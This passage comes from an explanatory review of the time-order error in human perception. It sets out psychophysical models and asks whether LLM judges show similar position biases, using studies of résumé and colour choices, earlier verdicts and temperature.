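| 700 ms | 600 ms | 58 | −195 | 274 | 137 |

Swapping the intervals reverses the difference term and leaves the other two unchanged. The two pairs have the same real difference, 100 ms, and differ only in overall length, but order favours the second interval in the longer pair and the first in the shorter pair. With the noise from the same fit, the observer would pick the 1,100 ms interval about 71% of the time when it comes second and 54% when it comes first. In the shorter pair, the effect is so strong that a 600 ms interval presented first seems longer than the 700 ms interval that follows it.

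If the weights are equal, the sum term disappears and the model reduces to a difference plus a constant shift. If they are unequal, an order shift measured on one set of pairs will be wrong for pairs with larger or smaller overall magnitudes.

### Evidence for a reference level

The model predicts that the same stimuli can produce opposite errors when the surrounding stimuli change. In *Factors producing and factors not producing time errors*, Hellström (1978) tested this with 60 students who compared the loudness of two one-second tones. The standard alternated between 50 and 70 decibels in some groups and between 30 and 50 in another. The comparison ranged from 4 decibels softer than the standard to 4 decibels louder, in equal steps, so an observer with no time-order error would choose each position equally often.

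When a 50-decibel standard came first and the session's other standard was 70 decibels, observers judged the first tone louder 549 times and the second louder 164 times. When the other standard was 30 decibels, the counts were 308 and 611. The error therefore depended on whether the tones were soft or loud relative to the others in that session. The fitted reference level was about 64 decibels for the louder set and 43 for the softer one, close to the middle of each range. In a small follow-up with standards of 66 and 70 decibels, all six observers had a more positive error for the softer standard, so the effect doesn't require a large gap between the standards.

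Studies of duration show a similar dependence on context. In *Interval discrimination across different duration ranges*, two groups showed a positive error for the shortest standard of their session and a negative one for the longest. One second was the longest standard for one of these groups and the shortest for a third group, but the third group's error was negative at every standard because participants tended to answer "long" throughout. Gao, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Duration Comparisons for Vision and Touch Are Dependent on Presentation Order*, also found very strong evidence that the effect of order on the point of subjective equality depended on the length of the standard.

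Hellström and colleagues ran a more demanding test of the model by moving the reference level. They first ran blocks of trials with a single standard, then mixed two standards within each block. The model predicted that mixing would shift the reference level for the first interval and so change the time-order error, and the results confirmed this.

Hellström's earlier loudness data also suggest that the time-order error is mostly a by-product of the weights. He tested 16 combinations of tone length and gap, and at first fitted each with its own two weights and its own constant. The constants could be predicted almost entirely from the weights. Replacing them with a single formula cut the number of fitted values from 49 to 36 and raised the unexplained variance only from 3.5% to 4.9%. If the constants were independent response biases, they would not be expected to follow the weights so closely.

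### An internal reference built from earlier trials

The sensation-weighting model doesn't specify how the reference level forms. The internal reference model, which Oliver Dyjas, Karin Bausenhart and Rolf Ulrich formulated in 2012, describes a process that updates it on every trial. The observer compares the second stimulus with an internal reference I, which combines the first stimulus X₁ with the reference from the previous trial:

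Iₙ = g · Iₙ₋₁ + (1 − g) · X₁,ₙ

Here n is the trial number and g is a weight from 0 up to, but not including, 1. If g is 0.3, the current trial's first stimulus contributes 70% of the reference, the previous trial's first stimulus contributes 21%, and the first stimulus from the trial before that contributes 6.3%. The second stimulus enters the comparison at full weight. In the sensation-weighting model's terms, s₁ is 0.7, s₂ is 1, and the reference level changes from trial to trial.

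Because s₁ can never exceed s₂, this model allows only a negative Type B effect or none. It explains the time-order error less well. When the comparison is longer than the standard as often as it is shorter, the reference stays close to the standard on average, so two equal stimuli should seem equal. The model needs a separate response criterion to produce a shift. Ellinghaus and colleagues, who generally favour this model, acknowledge that of the models they review, only sensation weighting can genuinely account for the classic time-order error.

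A positive Type B effect would count against the internal reference model, and Hellström and his colleagues had reported several such effects for brief intervals. In their 2020 experiment with flashes, the estimated ratio s₁/s₂ fell from about 1.15 for standards of 100 and 215 ms to 0.60 for 1,000 ms. The result for the brief standards was not statistically clear when they tested each duration separately, but a further analysis of individual differences supported it.

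In *Internal reference updating in visual duration discrimination*, Kelber, Ulrich and colleagues (2026) looked for a positive Type B effect under the conditions most likely to produce one. In four experiments, 160 observers each completed 720 trials comparing intervals marked by a red light. The standard lasted 80 or 500 ms, the gap between intervals was 200 or 900 ms, and the light was either on or off during each interval. The Type B effect was negative in all eight combinations, though it was weaker with the shorter gap, especially for the 80 ms standard.

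Kelber and colleagues think the earlier positive results may come from how researchers measured the difference limen. All seven conditions with a positive effect in previous duration studies used an adaptive staircase, which lengthens or shortens the comparison after each response to find the 25% and 75% points, then averages the comparisons near the end to estimate them. If the standard lasts only 50 ms, the staircase may approach zero before it reaches the 25% point. A sideways shift of the curve can then look like a change in slope. In simulations, the internal reference model produced apparently positive Type B effects under such conditions. Kelber and colleagues avoided this problem by presenting nine fixed comparison lengths in random order.

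These results weaken the claim that observers give the first interval more weight when judging visual duration. They are still consistent with unequal weighting, because a larger weight for the second interval predicts the same negative effects. They also may not apply to other stimuli. Hellström and colleagues point to loudness experiments in which the first of two brief tones had the larger weight when the gap between them was short, and those experiments did not use staircases to measure the difference limen.

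### Bayesian accounts

Moving a sensation towards a norm can make judgements more accurate on average. Suppose that an observer has a noisy memory x of a stimulus and knows that stimuli in the experiment cluster around m. If both the noise and the spread of the stimuli are normal, the best estimate is

estimate = w · x + (1 − w) · m, where w = σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₙ²)

Here σₛ is the spread of the stimuli and σₙ is the noise in the memory. If the two are equal, w is 0.5. If the noise is half as large as the spread, w is 0.8. An observer whose memory of the first stimulus is twice as noisy as their impression of the second could have weights of 0.5 and 0.8, not far from the 0.43 and 0.73 in the worked example. On this account, it is reasonable to weight the stimuli unequally because the observer has less reliable information about the first.

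*Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception* (Raviv, Lieder and colleagues, 2014) used this idea to explain two results that seemed to conflict. Participants heard two tones, one of which was always a 1,000 Hz reference, and reported which was higher in pitch. For 152 participants, the other tone could be higher or lower than the reference. They answered correctly more often when the reference came first (84.4% of trials) than when it came second (76.2%). For another 49 participants, the other tone was always higher, and the result reversed. They were correct on 75.5% of trials when the reference came first and 83.9% when it came second.

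In this explanation, memory moves the first tone towards the average of the earlier tones. When the other tone can be higher or lower than the 1,000 Hz reference, that average is close to 1,000 Hz. A reference played first is therefore remembered accurately, but another tone played first is remembered as closer to the reference and is harder to tell apart from it. When the other tone is always higher, the average lies above the reference. Suppose the average is 1,040 Hz and memory moves the first tone halfway towards it. If the reference comes before a tone of 1,030 Hz, the listener remembers it as 1,020 Hz, and the difference shrinks from 30 to 10 Hz. In the opposite order, the listener remembers the 1,030 Hz tone as 1,035 Hz, and the difference grows to 35 Hz. Large differences still shrink in that order, but the gain on difficult trials outweighs this.

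To test the explanation, Raviv and colleagues took the influence of past tones from an earlier experiment and fitted only the amount of noise for each block of trials. This model predicted responses better than one without influence from the past in 76% of blocks when the other tone was always higher, and in 66% when it could be higher or lower. It also did better than a model with a constant response bias in 80% and 70% of blocks, respectively, after a penalty for that model's extra parameter. The overall responses also showed little sign of a constant bias. The larger group chose "first higher" on 49.2% of trials, so a check for overall imbalance would have missed an order effect of eight percentage points in accuracy.

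The last few trials had a disproportionate influence, which fits the running update of the internal reference model better than it fits an ideal Bayesian observer. Once an ideal Bayesian observer has heard many tones, the range it expects should be nearly constant.

### Perception or response bias

For much of the twentieth century, many psychophysicists regarded the time-order error as a response bias or a flaw in the method. Jamieson and Petrusic (1975), in *Presentation order effects in duration discrimination*, distinguish three forms such a bias could take. An observer might prefer one response button, or might call the first stimulus greater only when it exceeds the second by some fixed amount. Alternatively, a separate bias might alter each impression before the observer compares them.

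Changing the question can test whether the time-order error comes from a preference for one response button. Jamieson and Petrusic asked five observers to choose the longer interval on a random half of the trials and the shorter on the rest. An observer who preferred the second button would call the second interval longer under one instruction and shorter under the other, so the error would reverse. The error never reversed. For example, one observer compared intervals of 5,015 and 5,515 ms. When the shorter interval came first, he was correct on 91% of trials when choosing the shorter and 94% when choosing the longer. When the longer interval came first, the figures were 34% and 25%. Some observers had sizeable button preferences, but these only made the error somewhat larger or smaller.

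Hellström ran a similar test with loudness. Half of the students judged whether the first tone was louder or softer than the second, and the other half judged the second tone against the first. A habit of answering "louder" would produce opposite errors in the two halves. Both halves more often judged the first tone louder for the 50-decibel pairs in the louder set with the standard first: 255 judgments to 68 when students judged the first tone, and 294 to 96 when they judged the second. The form of the question made no statistically significant difference in any condition, but each subgroup had only ten students, so the experiment could have missed a small response bias.

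These tests cannot rule out a shifted criterion. An observer who requires the first interval to seem at least 50 ms longer before calling it longer will show the same error whichever question the experimenter asks. However, the error changes with the stimuli, which is evidence against this explanation. In Hellström's experiment, the criterion would have had to favour the first tone in soft pairs and the second in loud ones. He concedes that sufficiently complicated decision rules could reproduce this pattern, but finds a perceptual explanation more plausible.

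The error also depends on the gap between the stimuli. Jamieson and Petrusic had 18 more students compare intervals of 5,000 and 5,400 ms. With a gap of half a second, they were correct on 86% of trials when the shorter interval came first and 40% when the longer one did. With a gap of eight seconds, they were correct on 79% and 59%. A response criterion could explain this only if it shifted with the gap in much the same way for most observers. The result also counts against the idea that the first interval simply fades in memory, since fading should make the error larger as the gap grows. The sensation-weighting model can explain it only if the weights, the reference level or the bias change with the gap.

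Response bias probably still contributes to the error. Hellström and colleagues found a positive error of about 3.5% of the standard at durations where the two weights were nearly equal, which they attribute to a bias towards answering "first longer". Schumacher and Voss (2023), in *Duration discrimination*, conclude that the evidence favours a perceptual cause but does not exclude decision biases. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2011), in *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks*, defend a response-based explanation in which observers who cannot decide have to guess.

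Response bias can also conceal a perceptual error. Jamieson and Petrusic note that observers in several studies without a time-order error had practiced extensively and were told after each trial whether they were right. These observers could have learned to shift their criterion until it offset the error. In the rearranged model, a new criterion changes only the constant, so it can cancel the sum term at only one overall magnitude, and it leaves the slopes of the curves unchanged. Kelber and colleagues sounded a tone after every wrong answer, but the difference in slope remained in all eight conditions.

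## Whether AI judges show the same pattern as human observers

In people, the time-order error can change direction with the strength of the two stimuli and with earlier trials. People are also more sensitive to changes in the stimulus at one position than at the other. AI judges also lean towards one position when two answers are equally good, and in one set of experiments the direction of the lean depended on how good both options were. There is less evidence that AI judges share the other features, and earlier trials cannot affect a judge that starts each comparison with an empty context.

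### Equal answers

People can show a time-order error even when two stimuli are identical, because their impressions are too noisy for them to tell that the stimuli match, whereas a language model can often recognise a duplicate. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight judges 40 comparisons of identical answers, with ties allowed, and all three called a tie every time. The judges also compared, in both orders, 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same checklist requirements. Llama-3.1-8B chose the same position in both orders on 58 pairs. Qwen2.5-14B did so on 32 pairs and preferred the same answer both times on another 27. Qwen2.5-32B chose the same position in both orders on only five pairs and called the other 55 a tie in at least one order.

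Identical answers are therefore a poor test of a judge that may declare ties. Llama-3.1-8B passed that test perfectly but chose by position on nearly every equal pair. A judge that has to choose can show an order effect even when the options are identical. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked models to choose between financial assets by writing a single letter. A consistent chooser would give the same asset the same probability under either label. Of six tests of rational choice, the models did worst on this one and one other.

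People usually favour the second of two equal stimuli, but AI judges don't consistently favour either position. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, they favoured the first response on average for every criterion and language. When judging relevance, they chose whichever response came first in both orders on 17.9% of pairs, and whichever came second on 2.9%. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), all three judges favoured the second response, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time.

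The range is even wider in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which covers 27 runs of models choosing between texts. GPT-3.5 picked the first text 11% of the time when judging film summaries, while Llama 3.1 70B picked it 92% of the time when judging product descriptions. Single runs can be unreliable, though, since GPT-3.5 picked the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another on the same day with the same film material.

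These mixed directions are consistent with a human-like mechanism. In the sensation-weighting model, the direction of the order effect depends on whether the items lie above or below the reference level, so different material should produce different directions. But unrelated biases in different models would produce the same mixture. A better test would keep the judge and the task fixed and vary the quality of both options together.

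### Better and worse options

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, ran this test on GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. The models had to choose the stronger of two résumés for the same job, or the better of two paint colours for a child's room. The résumés covered four professions in four quality tiers. The colours also had four tiers, which for GPT-4o-mini ran from aqua mist and soft sky blue down to onyx and obsidian. Within each tier, Yin and colleagues looked for a pair in which the model did not consistently prefer either option, so the quality difference in each pair was small.

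Every pair appeared in both orders. The table gives the share of choices that went to the first option at temperature 1, based on 100 comparisons per tier for colours and 192 for résumés.

| Judge and material | Best tier | Second tier | Third tier | Worst tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, colours | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, colours | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B, colours | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
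| Claude 4 Sonnet, colours | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, résumés | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, résumés | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, résumés | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |

Every model favoured the first option in the best tier and the second option in the worst tier, but the models switched at different points. Yin and colleagues added Claude 4 Sonnet to check that the pattern was not limited to small models.

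A constant order shift cannot change sign like this. Because the options in each pair were nearly equal, the shares convert roughly into values of b. For GPT-4o-mini's colour choices, b is 3.9, 2.1, −0.8 and −1.3 in the four tiers. Pooled over the tiers, the model chose the first colour about 60% of the time, which corresponds to a b of only 0.4. Pooling therefore hides most of the effect, as it did for JEV.

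The same figures imply that GPT-4o-mini gave the two positions unequal weight, although Yin and colleagues did not measure weights. The log-odds for the first colour were −1.3 when both colours were among the worst and 3.9 when both were among the best. Improving the first colour raises the log-odds and improving the second lowers them, so the two changes would have cancelled if the positions had equal weight. Because the log-odds rose by 5.2, the improvement in the first position must have counted for that much more than the improvement in the second.

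A judge that took the first option if it was good enough, and otherwise took the second, would show an extreme version of this weighting, because the quality of the second option would have no weight. The models cannot have followed this rule strictly. If two colours were both good enough, or neither was, the rule would pick each equally often over the two orders. But when Yin and colleagues compared neighbouring tiers of colours to check their labels, the better tier won more often in every case.

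Yin and colleagues suggest that a model may form a reference point from its training data, so that options above it look better than they are and options below it look worse. This alone can't explain the results, because order would make no difference if the contrast inflated two good options equally. The first option must also gain or lose more than the second, which again means unequal weights.

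The evidence is limited because each model saw only one pair of colours per tier, and one pair of résumés per profession and tier. The weaker résumés had less experience and fewer achievements to list, so they were probably also shorter, and length could have contributed to the shift. The shares also do not fall steadily with quality, since Llama 3 8B leaned more strongly towards the first colour in the second tier than in the best one.

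Choices among three options are even harder to explain. When GPT-4o-mini chose among three colours from the third tier, it picked the middle one 83% of the time. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a reference point does not obviously account for this.

### Human studies of liking

Psychologists had already found the dependence on quality in people, though Yin and colleagues describe it as apparently unique to language models. In 2012, Englund and Hellström reported an experiment in which people compared things named by printed words, such as apple and pear or headache and stomach ache. They completed statements of the form "apple I like more than pear". They tended to prefer the first of two attractive things and the second of two unattractive ones, as the models did. The effect varied linearly with how much people liked the pair.

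Music produces the opposite pattern. In 1967, S. D. Koh reported a study in which listeners compared the pleasantness of two musical excerpts played about six seconds apart. Other listeners had given the two excerpts in each pair equal average ratings. Koh's listeners preferred the second of two pleasant excerpts and the first of two unpleasant ones.

In *Time-Order Effects for Aesthetic Preference*, Hellström used shorter stimuli. In one experiment, 32 people saw pairs of colour patterns, each shown for a tenth of a second. In another, 30 people heard pairs of seven-note jingles. Each group compared five items in all possible pairs and in both orders, with gaps from a tenth of a second to four seconds. Hellström scored each item by how often the participant chose it, then used regression to estimate how much the first and second items' scores affected the choice. The second item's score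 had the larger effect in both experiments.

The sensation-weighting model accounts for both directions. If the first item has the greater weight, people prefer the first of two good items and the second of two poor ones. If the second item has the greater weight, both preferences reverse. Englund and Hellström estimated the weights in five experiments that they published in 2012 and 2013:

| What people compared | Participants | Weight of first item ÷ weight of second | Favoured of two liked items |
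|---|---|---|---|
| Printed words, with statements such as "I like more than" | 174 | 1.11 | First |
| Printed words, with arrows pointing to the preferred one | 168 | 0.99 | Neither |
| Colour patterns, side by side | 82 | 0.97 | Neither |
| Colour patterns, one after the other | 79 | 0.88 | Second |
| Jingles, one after the other | 80 | 0.72 | Second |

The ratios of 0.97 and 0.99 are not reliably different from 1. The models' preferences imply a ratio above 1, like the ratio for printed words with statements, but its size cannot be calculated from Yin and colleagues' data because their tiers have no common numerical scale.

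The low ratios for successive items fit the idea that people partly forget the first item and fill in the missing detail with an average. The results for side-by-side patterns fit it too, since neither pattern had to be remembered. A language model also has both texts available when it decides, so by this reasoning it should weight them about equally. Evidently it doesn't always, which suggests that human-like forgetting is not the cause of the unequal weighting.

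Hellström's paper on aesthetic preference is inconsistent about the sign of the time-order error. It labels the preference for the second of two pleasant excerpts a positive error, and the preference for the first of two unpleasant ones a negative error. This reverses Fechner's convention and the paper's own later usage, where a general preference for the second item is negative. The paper also explains the usual negative error by placing the stimuli below the reference level, but its equation requires them to be above it.

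### The wording of the question

The two experiments with printed words differ in how people gave their answers. A statement such as "apple I like more than pear" makes the apple the subject of the comparison and the pear the standard it is compared with. Englund and Hellström suspected that people give the subject more weight because they pay more attention to it. The alternative was that the word on the left gets more weight only because of its position.

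To separate these explanations, the researchers kept the words on the left and right of the page but removed the direction of comparison. Each of the 168 participants judged 24 pairs by marking a phrase with an arrow that pointed to the preferred word. The order effect no longer depended on how much people liked the pair, and the average weight was 0.76 on each side.

In a second experiment, 174 other participants saw the words one above the other, with the original statements between them. The dependence on liking returned, with weights of 0.72 for the upper word and 0.65 for the lower one. The upper word was the subject of the statements, so the wording explains these results better than left–right position does.

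Yin and colleagues used prompts without directional wording, which asked which of two colours was best for a child's room or told the model to select the stronger candidate. If the models worked like the participants in these experiments, their order preference should not have depended on quality. The effect in the models was also large enough to reverse almost every choice. In people, each step up a seven-step scale of liking changed the order effect by only about 0.07 of a step on the preference scale. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the models evidently show a strong effect without directional wording. They resemble people in the direction of the preference, but the cause may well be different.

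Wording that compares one item with another does not always favour the same position in people either. Hellström recounts a 1995 study by Wänke, Schwarz and Noelle-Neumann in which students compared tennis with soccer, using statements such as "A is more exciting than B". Tennis was rated more exciting by 35% of students when it came first and by 77% when it came second. When students compared their teachers, 55% rated male teachers more empathic if the question named them first, and 12% if it named them second.

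Hellström points out that a greater weight for the second item would explain both results if students liked sports more than average and liked teachers less than average. This explanation relies on an unmeasured assumption about the students' preferences. It also gives the greater weight to the second item, whereas in the printed-word experiments the first item had the greater weight.

Studies of language models have varied the wording of comparisons, but mostly to answer other questions. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) tested comparisons that had a correct answer, using 14 versions of each prompt with "more", "less" or "equal" in different places. As Pan and colleagues summarise the result, the models' answers shifted towards whichever of these words the prompt contained. Wording can therefore change the relation a model reports even when the facts stay the same, but this is different from changing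 the weight the model gives each item.

*Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) came closer to the necessary design. It asked GPT-3 whether one animal was smaller or bigger than another, and varied both the comparison word and the order of the animals. It used 240 versions of each question, but used them to test whether GPT-3 was more confident about animals that differ more in size. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) used 50 wordings to ask models which of two numbers, names or cities they preferred. Many of these wordings, such as asking which of the two is more appealing, treat both items alike.

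The human results suggest a more direct test. A judge could answer three versions of the question about the same pairs: "Which answer is better?", "Is answer A better than answer B?" and "Is answer B better than answer A?" If the judge gives more weight to the subject of the question, then when both answers are good, the second version should strengthen the preference for A, the first answer, and the third should weaken or reverse it. When both are poor, the changes should go the other way. A general tendency to say yes would instead favour the subject at every level of quality.

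### Delay and earlier verdicts

The time between two stimuli also affects how people compare them, though not for every kind of stimulus. With brief tones, the first has more weight when the gap is short, and the second has more when the gap exceeds about a second. Hellström's small jingle experiment showed a similar trend, with the two weights moving apart as the gap grew. The larger experiments with jingles and colour patterns showed no reliable effect of the gap, perhaps because jingles and patterns are easier to remember than the loudness of a tone.

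An AI judge has no comparable delay, and the nearest equivalent is the amount of text between the two answers. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that the rate of order flips on long answers varied substantially between judges and datasets. The datasets differ in more than length, so this does not show that length caused the variation. Shi and colleagues found that length was a weak predictor at best. A cleaner test would put irrelevant text of varying length between two fixed answers. If distance acts like delay, the relative weight of the first answer should fall as this text grows.

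AI judges and human observers differ even more clearly in how earlier trials can affect them. In Hellström's loudness experiment, the same pair of tones produced opposite errors depending on the other tones in the session. A judge called afresh for each pair has no such session, so any reference level it has must come from training, the instructions or the two answers themselves. If it comes from training, it should stay the same when the mix of answers in a benchmark changes, whereas a human observer's would move.

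Some developers save money by sending many items through one conversation, so the judge sees its earlier verdicts. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested 12 models on yes-or-no judgements in code review, content moderation and nutrition. Each item appeared either in a new conversation or after a series of verdicts that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The earlier verdicts changed the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average. Temkit notes that the simplest remedy is to start a new conversation for each item.

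*AMEL* supplied the earlier verdicts, while *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) let the judges produce their own. Three judges accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders, with all 30 in one context. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals after a rejection and 66.6% after an acceptance. The other two judges showed a similar pattern. This looks like a contrast effect, in which a good proposal makes the next one seem worse.

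Part of the gap would appear even if earlier verdicts had no effect on later ones. Each proposal occurs once per batch, so after an acceptable proposal has appeared, fewer acceptable ones remain. If a judge always accepted the same 21 of the 30 proposals, it would accept 20 of the other 29 after an acceptance and 21 of 29 after a rejection, a gap of 3.4 percentage points. That is more than half of the 6.4 observed. The 95% interval for the observed gap, 3.9 to 8.9 points, lies above 3.4, so the previous verdict probably has some influence, but it may be small.

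*Judged in Company* (2026) also finds that a verdict can depend on which other items share the context, and cites earlier work that found contrast effects in relevance judgements. All these studies concern items judged one at a time, so they do not show whether history changes the order effect within a pair.

The sensation-weighting model predicts that a judge that gives more weight to the first answer will change which position it favours as its reference level shifts. After a long run of excellent pairs in one conversation, the reference level should rise above two average answers, and the judge should favour the second. After a run of poor pairs, it should favour the first of the same two answers. If the order effect stayed the same after both runs, the judge's reference level would be fixed, or it would not have one.

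### A test with graded answers

The main experiment still missing is the standard one from psychophysics, which uses a graded series of items and plots a separate curve for each order. Yin and colleagues varied the level of quality but mainly compared near-equal options, which can reveal a shift in the curve but not its slope. They also compared neighbouring quality tiers, but reported only that the better one won, without separating the two orders.

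Usami and colleagues took ten tasks with five requirements each and created answers that met successively more of them, so the better answer in each pair was known in advance. When the answers differed by one requirement, Llama-3.1-8B chose the better one in 61% of comparisons, Qwen2.5-32B in 94% and Qwen2.5-14B in all of them. When they differed by five, all three judges always chose the better one.

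These figures combine the two orders, so they cannot show whether an extra requirement counted for more in one position. The steps also need to be small, because Qwen2.5-14B chose by position on more than half of the equal pairs but made no errors once the answers differed by a single requirement. Its curves would go from chance to certainty in one step, with no slope to measure.

A fuller version could use tasks with ten small requirements and answers that meet from one to nine of them. The answers should be similar in length and come in several wordings. The judge would compare standard answers that meet three, five or seven requirements with comparison answers that meet up to two more or two fewer, and would see each pair in both orders. The labels A and B should vary independently of position, and each comparison should start in a new context. The experimenter would read the label probabilities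 without asking for written reasoning, then plot the log-odds of the judge choosing the comparison answer against the number of requirements that answer meets, with one line for each order.

Suppose that the judge's log-odds for the first answer follow

log-odds = w₁q₁ − w₂q₂ + c

where q₁ and q₂ are the numbers of requirements met, w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two positions, and c is a constant. If both weights are 1 and c is 0.8, the judge has a constant order shift. If w₁ is 1.2, w₂ is 0.8 and c is −2, the judge has unequal weights and a reference level of 5. On equal answers, the two judges would choose the first this often:

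| Quality of both answers | Constant shift | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69% | 31% |
| 5 | 69% | 50% |
| 7 | 69% | 69% |

A test that used only good answers, at level 7, could not distinguish these judges, but comparing the slopes for the two orders could. The two lines would be parallel for the judge with a constant shift. For the judge with unequal weights, each extra requirement would add 1.2 to the comparison answer's log-odds when it came first and 0.8 when it came second. This is a positive Type B effect, whereas people judging durations usually show a negative one.

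If the results of Yin and colleagues extend to written answers, AI judges should differ from people in which order makes them more sensitive, even though both weight the two positions unequally. The lines might also separate only where the answers are almost equal and meet again on either side. A judge that relies on position when it cannot tell the answers apart would produce that shape, whereas a constant shift or fixed unequal weights would not.

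## Guessing between near-equal answers and allowing ties

A judge might rely on position only when it cannot tell two answers apart. This would be a milder fault than a constant order shift or unequal weights, because the guesses would not change any real preference. A judge that could declare a tie would not have to guess. Psychophysicists have a model of such guessing, but they disagree about whether people follow it.

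### The indecision model

The simple difference model assumes that an observer always leans one way, however slightly. Experimenters don't fully believe this, because they often tell observers to guess when two stimuli seem equal. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana build this guessing into the model in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (2017). They also point out a contradiction in the standard theory. For tasks where observers report whether two stimuli are the same or different, the theory includes a zone around zero in which the stimuli seem equal, but it omits this zone for tasks where they report which stimulus is greater.

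Let D be the first impression minus the second. (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana subtract the other way round, which only reverses the signs.) Each impression has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, so D has a standard deviation of √2 around its mean, m. The observer judges the first stimulus greater when D is above a boundary c₁ and the second greater when D is below a lower boundary c₂. Between the boundaries, the observer is undecided. The three probabilities are

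P(first) = Φ((m − c₁) / √2)

P(undecided) = Φ((c₁ − m) / √2) − Φ((c₂ − m) / √2)

P(second) = Φ((c₂ − m) / √2)

An observer who has to choose will guess whenever D falls between the boundaries. If g is the probability of guessing "first", the observer answers "first" with probability P(first) + g · P(undecided).

Suppose the boundaries are at −1 and 1 and the observer guesses "first" 80% of the time. The table shows what happens when one stimulus leads the other by a given amount, measured in standard deviations of a single impression.

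| Lead | Leading stimulus judged greater | Undecided | Other stimulus judged greater | Forced choice: leader wins when first | Forced choice: leader wins when second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 52% | 24% | 66% | 34% |
| 1 | 50% | 42% | 8% | 84% | 58% |
| 2 | 76% | 22% | 2% | 94% | 80% |
| 3 | 92% | 8% | 0.2% | 98% | 94% |

The judgements themselves are the same in either order, so the order effect in the forced choices comes only from guessing. The effect shrinks from about 30 points when the stimuli are equal to about 5 points when one leads by 3.

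An analyst could easily mistake this guessing for a constant order shift. On the log-odds scale, the forced choices in all four rows imply a shift b of about 0.65. Fitting a shifted criterion would reproduce the percentages closely but underestimate the observer's sensitivity by about 15%. Guessing cannot explain the Type B effect, however, because if g is the same on every trial, the psychometric curves for the two orders are mirror images with the same difference limen.

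### Evidence from human observers

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana first tested the idea in detection tasks, where a faint signal appears in one of two intervals and the observer says which. Accuracy often depends on whether the signal comes first or second. *The difference model with guessing explains interval bias* (2010) describes an experiment that recorded guesses separately, and the remaining responses showed no order effect.

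*Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* reanalysed published data and found that forced choices cannot distinguish a model with guessing from a model with a shifted criterion. Both models fitted the choices equally well but gave different estimates of sensitivity. Data that included an "undecided" response supported the guessing model.

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana simulated 2,000 sets of responses from known boundaries, with 40 trials at each of 11 stimulus levels in each order. They recovered the boundaries well from three-response data and very poorly from the same number of forced choices. Fechner used the three-response format widely, but it fell out of use after the arrival of signal detection theory, in which an observer compares noisy evidence with a single criterion.

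Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019), in *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, found that signal detection theory fitted better than the indecision model. Their participants judged which way a striped patch was tilted by comparing it with an imagined reference point. Moving the reference to the other side reversed the key that went with each tilt, which separated perceptual bias from a preference for one response. Of 32 participants, 30 had a perceptual bias and 15 had a response bias. Linares and colleagues fitted both models to the 19 sets of responses with a clear response bias. Signal detection theory fitted better in 18 of them, and in all 19 when the indecision model had symmetric boundaries.

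This comparison is weak evidence about order effects. The participants saw only one patch at a time and had no "undecided" response. The comparison also used the Akaike information criterion, which penalises a model for each extra parameter. The full indecision model has two more parameters than its rival, so the criterion favours the rival if both fit forced choices about equally well. The result means that guessing isn't needed to explain these responses, though the participants may still have guessed.

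A stronger objection is that some time-order errors change direction with the size of the stimuli. Guessing could explain these errors only if observers guessed "first" for some stimuli and "second" for others.

### Hidden preferences at low temperature

Experimenters can control a language model's randomness directly, which they can't do with a person. Temperature divides the log-odds before the model draws a letter, so a model at temperature 0 always writes the more probable letter. Yin and colleagues used this control to test whether order effects harmlessly break ties or override a real preference.

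At temperature 0, the three main models in Yin and colleagues' study chose the same position at least 98% of the time in every colour tier. This figure is weak evidence of how common order effects are, because the researchers had selected pairs in which neither colour consistently won. A nearly deterministic model must choose the same position almost every time in such a pair.

The model could be indifferent between the two colours, or have a preference that is smaller than its order shift. Suppose the preference d is 0.5 and the order shift b is 1. At temperature 1, the preferred colour wins 82% of the time when it comes first and 38% when it comes second, or 60% overall. At temperature 0.2, it wins 99.9% and 8% of the time, or 54% overall. At temperature 0, it always wins when it comes first and always loses when it comes second, so the verdicts no longer show any preference between the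 colours.

Yin and colleagues define three classes of preference by how often an option wins when both orders appear equally often:

- A robust preference is one where the same option wins in both orders at temperature 0 and wins more than half the time at temperature 1.
- A fragile preference is one where each option wins half the time at temperature 0, but one of them wins more than half the time at temperature 1.
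- A model is indifferent if each option wins half the time at both temperatures.

If the model has no preference between two answers, position only breaks the tie, but if it has a preference weak enough for position to override, it chooses the less preferred answer in one of the two orders.

To tell these cases apart, Yin and colleagues ran 600 comparisons of each colour pair at temperature 1. They found a statistically significant preference in eight of the 12 combinations of model and tier, and five of these would remain significant after correcting for 12 tests. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, chose black over hot pink for a child's room 61% of the time. They also found a preference in five of 12 résumé pairs. Many of the order effects were therefore not simple tie-breaking.

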